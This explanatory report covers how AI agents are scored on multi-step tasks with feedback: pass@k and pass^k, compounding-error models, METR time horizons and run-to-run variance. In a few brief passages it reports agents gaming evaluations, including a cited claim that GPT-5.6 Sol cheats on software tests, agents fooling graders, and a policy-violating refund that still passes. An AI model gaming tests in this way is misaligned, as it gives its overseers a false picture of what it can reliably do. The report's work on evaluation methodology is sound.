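# Measuring whether AI agents reliably complete tasks that depend on feedback

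## What a task with feedback is, and how agents are scored on it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action through a tool, such as running a command or writing to a customer, then reads the result and uses it to choose its next action. AI developers, academic groups and government institutes test agents by setting them tasks and counting how many they complete. The score may overstate what a user can count on, or understate what the agent could do with more time or better tools. Much of the research on agent testing is about which of these is happening, and by how much.

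In this report, a run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final submission or the cut-off. Feedback is whatever the agent observes during a run about the effects of its actions.

### A repair, step by step

Program repair is the usual example of a task with feedback. The agent gets a bug report and a copy of the code, which it has to change until the bug is gone. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built an early agent for this work and recorded its behaviour on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects.

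The agent usually began by writing a short script to trigger the bug, or by looking for the code responsible. It searched whole directories and then single files, using the error message and names in the bug report as search terms. In one run it opened a 3,093-line file for solving equations in whole numbers, read lines 401 to 409, concluded that the code failed to check that all the powers in an equation are the same, and replaced four lines. The file viewer then displayed the changed passage. The natural next step after an edit is to rerun the script to see whether the error remains. In the successful runs, editing and running Python were the two most frequent actions at every step from the fifth onwards, with more searching when a rerun revealed something new. Yang and colleagues call this pattern "edit, then execute" loops. The agent submitted its work when it judged it finished.

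Much of this is recovery from the agent's own mistakes. In 51.7% of the runs with the model GPT-4 Turbo, a syntax checker rejected at least one edit. The agent had a 90.5% chance of eventually making a valid edit, but this fell to 57.2% after one rejection. So the feedback helped, but the agent still often failed to use it.

In other tasks, by contrast, the model can write the whole answer in advance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 such tasks written by hand. In one problem, the model must write a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The description contains everything the model needs. The model writes the function from first line to last and never sees the results of the tests, which are run afterwards. Programmers work by trial and correction, which Chen and colleagues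 approximated by drawing up to 100 independent samples per problem and keeping one that passed. The approximation is loose because no sample uses anything learned from an earlier failure.

Feedback can also be information from a conversation or a database, rather than an error message. In the customer-service test *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer, and the agent serves the customer through database tools while following a company policy. One customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent starts out knowing none of this and can't work it out by thinking beforehand. It has to learn what she wants from the conversation and look up the prices in the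 database.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, give the loop a compact formal statement. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment. Its context is everything that has happened so far,

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and it draws its next action $a_t$ from a distribution $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. A HumanEval problem is the degenerate case: one observation (the description), one action (the function), and the run is over. In a repair, $o_2$ depends on $a_1$, $o_3$ depends on $a_1$ and $a_2$, and so on. A bad action therefore does more than waste a step. It changes what the agent reads from then on, for worse if the agent builds on the mistake, for better if the resulting error message exposes it. Yao and colleagues also let the model write "thoughts", which are actions that change nothing outside and bring back no observation, and merely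 extend the context.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent, which works in a feedback loop, resolved 12.47% of the SWE-bench tasks. The same model resolved 1.31% when a keyword search picked out some files and it wrote the whole patch in one go. These scores are out of date, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports models above 80% on a vetted part of SWE-bench. The ratio between them is still informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the agent could also look for its own files and, on a 300-task subset, cost 8 to 13 times as much per solved task.

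Observations do not always help. In the ReAct experiments, a model answering questions that required several Wikipedia passages scored 27.4% when it could search Wikipedia between its thoughts and 29.4% when it reasoned from memory alone. On a fact-checking test, it scored higher with search, 60.9% against 56.3%. Yao and colleagues read 200 of the question-answering runs, half of them failures. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of the failures with search. In 23% of the failures with search, the search had returned nothing useful. Reasoning errors, which included repeating the same step over and over, accounted for 47% of the failures with search, compared with 16% of those from memory.

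### The parts of a test

An agent test has more parts than a test of single answers, and each part can change the score. The table uses SWE-agent's program repair as an example.

| Part | What it is | In the repair test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that writes each action | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Scaffold | The prompts, tools and loop code around the model | SWE-agent |
| Tools | The actions open to the agent | Search, view, edit, run commands |
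| Environment | Whatever the tools act on | The project's code on a Linux machine |
| Budget | The limit on tokens, turns, time or money | Four US dollars per task |
| Stopping rule | What ends the run | The agent submits, or the money runs out and the edits so far count as the submission |
| Grader | What turns the submission into a pass or a fail | A program that applies the patch and runs the project's tests |

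The harness is the software that hosts the test and runs, records and grades the agent. Anthropic uses "agent harness" for the scaffold in the table, while *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scaffold from harness roughly as above. The transcript is the harness's record of a run, including the agent's actions, tool results and visible reasoning.

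The scaffold passes observations from the environment to the model and can edit them on the way. When a search in SWE-agent matched more than 50 places, the scaffold withheld all the results and suggested a narrower query. When a command ran without printing anything, the scaffold added a sentence confirming that it had succeeded. It also shortened all but the last five observations to a single line each. Better editing raises the score. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 11% of the 300-task subset with a bare Linux command line and 18% with SWE-agent's tools and formatting. Any score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold and shouldn't be credited to the model alone.

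The grader normally gives the agent no feedback during the task. An agent that runs its own script gets evidence about its repair, but it learns the grader's result only after it finishes the task, if at all. In some experiments, the evaluator tells the agent whether a submission is correct while the agent is still working. This is called oracle feedback, and it is rarely available in real work.

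Graders also differ in what they check. An agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but Anthropic advises checking whether the reservation exists in the database. In τ-bench, for example, the grader compares the final database with the single correct end state and searches the agent's messages for any figures the customer needed (54.04 and 41.64 in the water-bottle case). The agent passes only if both checks succeed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still pass after violating the policy by issuing a return the customer never confirmed. Graders also fail in many other ways that can be found only by reading the transcripts.

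### Capability, reliability and three ways to count

An agent's capability is what it can achieve at least sometimes under favourable conditions, while its reliability is how consistently it achieves the result under the conditions of use. This idea of reliability comes from engineering, where an item is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) takes that definition from the US standards institute NIST and applies it to agents, stating that an agent that completes a task in 70% of runs does not reliably complete it and may fail on any given attempt.

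Testers summarise repeated runs with three numbers. Suppose an agent succeeds on a given task with probability $p$, in independent runs that each start afresh, and write $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all tasks in the test. Then

$$\text{pass@1} = \mathbb{E}[p], \qquad \text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}\left[p^k\right].$$

Pass@1 is the average share of runs that succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ if $p$ is the probability that a single run succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all $k$ runs succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in τ-bench because a company that repeatedly answers the same kind of request needs the agent to get it right every time.

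Nobody knows $p$, of course. In practice a tester runs each task $n$ times, counts $c$ successes, and works out what share of all possible sets of $k$ runs from those $n$ contains only successes, or only failures:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

Both estimates are right on average, although with few runs per task they can be a long way off.

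Two agents can have the same pass@1 but differ in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose agent A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 50% chance of solving any given task on each run. Over five runs of a task, B has a $0.5^5$, or 1 in 32, chance of succeeding every time and the same chance of failing every time.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
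| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |

A test that runs each task once gives both A and B about 50%, so it cannot tell them apart, even though they are very different to a user. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, people can do those tasks themselves and give it the others. This works for A but not for B, which may fail any task at any time.

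B's advantage is that it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but somebody has to recognise the success. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of $k$ samples when an oracle that knows the tests does the choosing. Their best model solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample, and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among 100 samples. When they instead chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%, which lost most of the gain from taking 100 samples.

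A and B are the two extremes for a given pass@1. If the average success rate is $m$, pass^k can be as high as $m$, when the agent always passes or always fails each task, and as low as $m^k$, when it has the same chance of passing every task. Real agents fall between the two. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs and had a pass^8 of about 25%. An agent of type A would have had a pass^8 of 61%, and one of type B would have had 2%. A published pass@1 is therefore not enough to calculate pass^k. Anthropic illustrates the measure with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three runs in a row with probability $0.75^3$, about 42%. This calculation is correct for a single task or a set of equally hard tasks, but gives too low a number for other sets.

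Even pass^k measures only one part of reliability, which Rabanser and colleagues call consistency. They list three others: whether the agent copes with small changes in wording or tools, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do.

### Which way a score errs

Suppose a company wants an agent to issue refunds without supervision. If the test score overstates the agent's reliability, the company will pay the wrong people. If the score understates it, the company will only keep using human staff for longer than necessary. It is therefore safer to rely on the lower estimate, using a measure such as pass^k under ordinary working conditions. The score an agent needs also depends on whether a person supervises it. Princeton University's researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but too low for one that works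 alone.

Suppose instead that a government institute wants to rule out that a model could break into a computer network. The dangerous error here is to underestimate the model. A low score may mean that the model can't do it, or that the testers gave it a clumsy scaffold, stopped it early, or counted its refusals as failures. An attacker can improve the scaffold, pay for longer runs and try again, and can often see whether an attempt has worked, so one success in fifty tries may be enough. The relevant score is therefore closer to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, measured with the best setup the testers can find. If estimates of the model's ability differ, the higher one is the more cautious.

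Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to settle the purpose of a test before anything else. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Testers who want an upper bound on ability may rewrite the prompts between runs until the model stops refusing or misreading the task, while those who want to measure typical performance should stay close to how people will use the system. The guidance leaves the special problems of agents to other documents, but this distinction applies directly to agents.

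A single score can be too high for one reader's purposes and too low for another's. Kirgis and colleagues observe that if a test is supposed to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a token limit that halts the agent halfway makes the measurement invalid. If the claim is only about that exact model with that scaffold and limit, the score is accurate, but it may not carry over to other conditions. Allowing extra attempts and a higher token limit doesn't produce a score that suits both readers, because it brings the test closer to what an attacker could achieve and, for most deployments, further from what a customer would get.

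A score overstates how dependably an agent works when the agent got lucky, received feedback it wouldn't get on the job, fooled the grader, or worked on tasks tidier than real ones. The evidence for this comes from repeated trials, experiments with feedback, audits of transcripts, and records of agents doing real work. Audits, experiments with budgets, and tests for dangerous capabilities also show that a score can be too low, because the budget, the scaffold or a faulty test stopped the agent before it had done all it could. Mathematical models and runs without a fixed end are relevant to both problems, since an agent has more chances over a long task to make mistakes and to notice them.

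## Mathematical models of success over many steps

An agent that seldom makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most long tasks. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, so that success on one makes success on another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

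$$P(\text{success}) = p \times p \times \cdots \times p = p^n.$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore completes a 100-step task with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The chance that it has made no mistakes drops below one half at step 69. To complete 100 steps nine times out of ten, it would have to get about 99.9% of steps right, making about a tenth as many mistakes. The formula has the same form as pass^k for a single task, except that the exponent counts steps within one run instead of separate runs.

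### Adding recovery

The formula treats every mistake as final. In program repair this is plainly wrong, because an agent can rerun its script, see that the bug is still there and try something else. Suppose the agent makes a mistake on each step with probability $\varepsilon$ and manages to notice and repair a share $r$ of its mistakes. A step then does lasting damage with probability $\varepsilon(1-r)$, and

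$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1-\varepsilon(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $r = 90\%$, the chance of lasting damage is 0.1% per step. The agent then completes the 100-step task with probability $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. Repairs add little work here because the agent makes only about one mistake per 100 steps. If each repair took ten more steps, the run would grow to about 109 steps and the chance of success would still be just under 90%.

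| Share of mistakes repaired | Lasting damage per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Recovery slows the decline in an agent's chance of success, but doesn't stop it if each step has the same nonzero chance of causing lasting damage. The agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes has about the same chance of success over 1,000 steps as the agent without repairs has over 100. The continuing decline matters most for agents that operate without a fixed end.

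### What the 90% depends on

Both formulas follow from their assumptions, but they don't show whether a real agent meets those assumptions. Fairly small departures from the assumptions change the answer a lot.

Steps in real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent averages 99% accuracy over 100 steps but has only a 50% chance of getting one of them right. It must then get the other steps right about 99.5% of the time, and without recovery it completes the task 30% of the time, instead of the 37% expected if all steps were equally difficult. For a given average, unequal steps always lower the probability of getting every step right, so a tester who knows only an agent's average accuracy per step will tend to overestimate how often it completes the task.

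When errors are not independent, the success rate can be higher or lower than it would be if they were. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in half its runs and gets 98% of steps right in the other half. Its average accuracy is again 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks because many of its mistakes fall in runs that an earlier mistake had already ruined. This clustering does no harm when a single mistake ruins the task, but it can hurt an agent that relies on recovery, since an agent misled by its own earlier errors may make more of them and become worse at noticing them.

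The recovery formula also assumes that the agent can undo every mistake it notices. A programmer can revert an edit, but a refund paid to the wrong customer may be impossible to recover. If one mistake in five is permanent and the agent repairs 90% of the rest, its success over 100 steps falls from 90% to about 76%. Mistakes may be easier to undo in tests than in real work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, runs a widely cited suite of software tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of these tasks are "punishing", so an agent that does well on them has mostly been able to try again.

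Finally, the agent has to both notice its mistakes and repair them, and the share $r$ combines the two. An agent that repairs 90% of the mistakes it notices, but notices only half of them, completes the 100-step task 58% of the time. An agent that noticed every mistake but repaired only 57% of them, SWE-agent's rate after a rejected edit, would complete it about 65% of the time. A check can also flag correct work, which the agent may then break.

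### The older result on compounding errors

The worry about compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the central theorem, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the excess.

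The number of wrong steps can grow with the square of the task's length because a learner may not recover from its first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the informal argument. The learner makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and if it never recovers, it gets that step and all later ones wrong, a total of $T-t+1$. With an error rate of 1%, such a learner averages 0.5 wrong steps in a 10-step task, 2 in a 20-step task and 37 in a 100-step task. A learner that recovered immediately would average 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Recovery is difficult because the learner has only studied situations that the expert reached, and a mistake may put it in one that the expert never reached, where it has no example to copy.

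Ross and colleagues also show when the growth is linear. They write $u$ for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, and $u$ stays small whenever the expert could recover within a few steps. Their training method, DAgger, lets the learner act, collects the expert's choices for the situations that arose, and trains the learner on those as well. This can teach the learner to recover from mistakes where recovery is possible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions about the task, no method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if the learner can consult the expert as it acts.

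These theorems bound the total loss over a run, whereas $p^n$ is the probability of a run with no mistakes. Both approaches show the importance of recovering from mistakes. The bounds describe the worst case, so they don't predict how any particular agent will perform.

### How METR fits a time horizon

Comparing such models with data requires a measure of length that works across tasks. Steps don't provide one, because agents don't divide their work into steps of a standard size. METR uses the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

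METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times it uses estimates, or times from quality checks of the task. It then launches six independent runs of the agent on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success $S(t)$ on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes:

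$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The curve passes 50% at $t = h$, the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it falls. It passes 80% at $t = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, the 80% horizon. If $\beta = 1$, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if the curve is flatter, the fraction is smaller.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, starts with the statement that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The figure measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The figure applies to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, clearly specified and graded by a program. The people METR times also know less about the background than an employee would, so METR expects its times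 to be longer than someone who knows the project would need.

At its 50% horizon, an agent can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

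A user who wants to hand over work will care more about the 80% horizon or a 99% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, but this is an extrapolation from the similar growth of the 50% and 80% horizons.

Uncertainty in the human times also makes the horizons less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The trend is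 better established than any single horizon, because the rate at which horizons double from model to model changed by less than 10% in every variation.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

Fitting the curve requires both tasks that the agent solves and tasks that it fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the hard tasks set the upper limit, and that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, little was left to set it. METR's estimate for that model was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. METR's enlarged suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, but only five are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on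 software tests*. Estimates in that range therefore depend on a few tasks and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond them. Since May 2026, METR has labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. The treatment of cheating can affect the estimate even more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treats cheating.

On November 20, 2026, METR released an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times. Longer tasks address the lack of an upper limit, but they are also the hardest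 to obtain human times for. Results were weaker on open-ended work. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

### A half-life for agents

Kwa and colleagues chose the logistic curve because it fits reasonably well, and it implies no particular account of how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an account. Suppose that in every minute of a task, counted in human time, an agent that has succeeded so far has the same small chance of failing. Writing $\lambda$ for this failure rate and $T_{50}$ for the 50% horizon,

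$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

With very short steps, $p^n$ becomes exponential decay, as in radioactive decay, so the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains how an agent can complete one eight-hour task but not two in a row.

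In the model, the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The horizon for a success rate $q$ is $\ln q/\ln 0.5$ times as long. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed at least 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than two minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

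Ord read the good fit of this curve as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from their mistakes. The inference about recovery is weak, because the recovery model above also gives a constant, though lower, failure rate. An agent that makes one mistake per thousand steps and repairs none has the same curve as an agent that makes ten and repairs nine.

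The 0.32 ratio is easier to test. The table compares it with the 50% and 80% horizons that METR estimated on its original suite of 170 tasks. Ord gives both horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of LessWrong comments, relays those for GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the half-life model holds | 80% horizon on METR's curve | Ratio found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
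| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

The half-life rule's prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in Ord's data, and Ord considered the difference to be within the noise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the predicted horizon is too long by a factor of more than three. Applied to that model's 50% horizon, the rule predicts a success rate on tasks of an hour and a half that the model reached only on tasks of about half an hour.

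The size of the gap depends partly on how the curves are fitted. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, after publishing these figures. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's public run data with a different procedure and obtained a steeper curve for GPT-5, which implies a ratio of about 0.29, close to Ord's. But the ratio in Zhao's fit is still below 0.25 for three of the five strongest models on the original suite.

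In figures from real work, success also fell much less with task length than a common half-life would imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports its agents' success rate on internal research tasks in October 2026 as 46% for tasks that need two to four hours of human work and 35% for tasks that need four to eight. If all the tasks shared one half-life, doubling their length would square the success rate, giving 21% for the longer tasks. In March the two rates were 23% and 13%, and squaring the first gives 5%. This is a rough check, since the longer tasks may differ in kind from the shorter ones.

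Human success rates don't fit the model well either. The human testers in METR's data succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, the model predicts a success rate of 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord's text gives 6.25% as the prediction for 12 hours, but that is the model's value for 6 hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the human curve may be flatter simply because it averages over people of different ability.

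### Why the curve is flatter than a half-life

The same averaging can flatten an agent's curve, as Ord noted in a footnote, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Take an agent that fails at a constant rate on every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 20 hours on the others. Its success rate over the whole collection is

$$S(t) = \tfrac12\, 2^{-t/30} + \tfrac12\, 2^{-t/1200},$$

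with $t$ in minutes. This curve passes 80% at about 21 minutes and 50% at about 118 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, which is what METR's figures for GPT-5 show. At short lengths the hard tasks produce nearly all the failures. At lengths of several hours the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks anyway, so only the slow decline on the easy ones remains. The overall failure rate appears to fall with length even though it is constant within every single task.

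Other analysts took the flat curve as evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao reports that Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to the data in January 2026. These have the form $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$, where $s$ is the scale and $\kappa$ is the shape. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa = 1$, as in the half-life model, and falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is smaller. Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. With a shape of 0.7, an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks completes 70% of two-hour tasks, compared with 64% under the half-life model. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

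A falling failure rate would help agents complete long tasks, because an agent that had got through the first hours would be less likely to fail in the next. Zhao proves that the horizon curve can't establish that the rate falls. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates would produce exactly METR's logistic curve. With a different mixture of easy and hard tasks, failure rates that rise within each task could also produce it. More data of the same kind would not help, since falling, constant and rising failure rates are all consistent with the same curve.

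Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If a task has a constant failure rate $\lambda$, two runs of length $t$ both succeed with probability $e^{-\lambda t} \times e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-2\lambda t}$, which is also the chance that a single run of length $2t$ succeeds. This holds for each task, and therefore for the average, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The length at which two runs both succeed half the time should then be half the ordinary 50% horizon, and for four runs it should be a quarter. If the failure rate fell within tasks, the four-run horizon would be shorter than a quarter. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría fitted the four-run curves to METR's data and found a horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run one, on average over the models. That is longer than a quarter, as a rising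 failure rate would produce.

In Zhao's main analyses, no model's confidence interval lay entirely within the range for a falling rate. For the five strongest models on the original suite, every interval lay entirely within the range for a rising rate. Zhao based these intervals on runs from different batches, because runs launched together might fail for the same technical reasons and so agree more than they should. On the enlarged suite, the result depends on the source of the human times. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten strongest models had an interval clearly within the range for a rising rate. The preprint is recent and has a single author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code.

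Even if the result holds, it has two possible explanations. Agents' errors may compound within a task, so that the failure rate rises as the agent works. Or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent from the start. METR's data fit both explanations because they contain each task at only one length. Zhao points out that telling the two apart would require running agents many times on the opening part of a task, on a longer part, and on the whole task.

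## Studies that run the same task many times

An agent's score on a whole benchmark can stay almost constant from run to run while its results on individual tasks change a lot. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 six times on their 300-task subset, and all six scores fell between 17.3% and 18.7%. Yet the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 17.9% with one run to 23.9% with two and 32.7% with six. We can use these figures to calculate pass^2, the share of tasks solved in both of two runs. Adding the scores from two runs counts those tasks twice, so pass^2 is 2 × 17.94 − 23.89, or about 12.0%. SWE-agent therefore had only about a two-in-three chance of solving a task again after solving it once.

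*AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, shows the same thing with a newer model. The study ran GLM-5.1 five times, choosing it because it could finish many tasks but was inconsistent enough to reveal variation. The overall quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.9. But of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

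### How far a single run can mislead

The average is steadier than the individual results because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. If an agent succeeds on each task with its own probability $p$, the runs are independent and the benchmark has $M$ tasks, then a score from one run per task has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{M}}.$$

Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add nothing to the expected spread between runs, and tasks it passes half the time add the most. For SWE-agent, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. The six actual scores had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, so they agreed more closely than six runs usually would.

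In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on a larger scale. They tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperature settings, and ran each of these twelve setups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a vetted part of SWE-bench, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each setup, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If a developer runs an old and a new agent once each and the new one scores 2 or 3 points higher, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

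Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each token (a word or part of a word). At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable token and repeat itself exactly. In practice, rounding in the computation depends on the hardware and on how the server groups its requests, and a tiny difference can change which token the model chooses. The scores in the study varied at least as much at zero as at the usual settings. DeepSWE-preview, with the simpler of the two scaffolds, also did worse at zero, solving 20.4% of tasks compared with 31.4% at its usual temperature, while Devstral-2 solved about 64% at both. Testers who set the temperature to zero won't make their results repeatable, and they may measure a worse agent than the one people use.

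In one example, the model Qwen3-32B ran twice at temperature zero on a task to change the Paginator class in Django, a Python web framework. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code. In the first run, the model then searched a single file and inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

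Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that small early differences cascade into different outcomes. This is plausible, since everything the model writes becomes part of its later input. But pairs of runs almost always diverged within the first 1% of their length, even when both ended with the same result, so early divergence alone can't explain why only some tasks have mixed results.

Scores can also vary widely between runs when graders award partial credit. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Qwen scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while Doubao scored 0.10 all three times. This task was chosen as an illustration, so its scores don't show how common such swings are.

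Rankings based on single runs are therefore unreliable. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave 107 planning and scheduling tasks to fourteen combinations of model and scaffold, and ran all but one of the combinations only once. GPT-5.4 came first with 35.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 34.6%, a difference of one task. With 107 tasks, a score of about 35% can have a standard deviation as high as 4.6 percentage points, so the two agents might well change places in a second run.

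### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Pass^k is harder to estimate than an average score. The unbiased estimator given earlier, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, is the share of all sets of $k$ runs that contain no failure. A simpler formula, $(c/n)^k$, raises the observed success rate to the power $k$, but it is biased and can give a very different result. For four successes in five runs and $k=5$, the unbiased estimator gives 0, because the only set of five runs includes the failure. The simpler formula gives $0.8^5$, or about 0.33.

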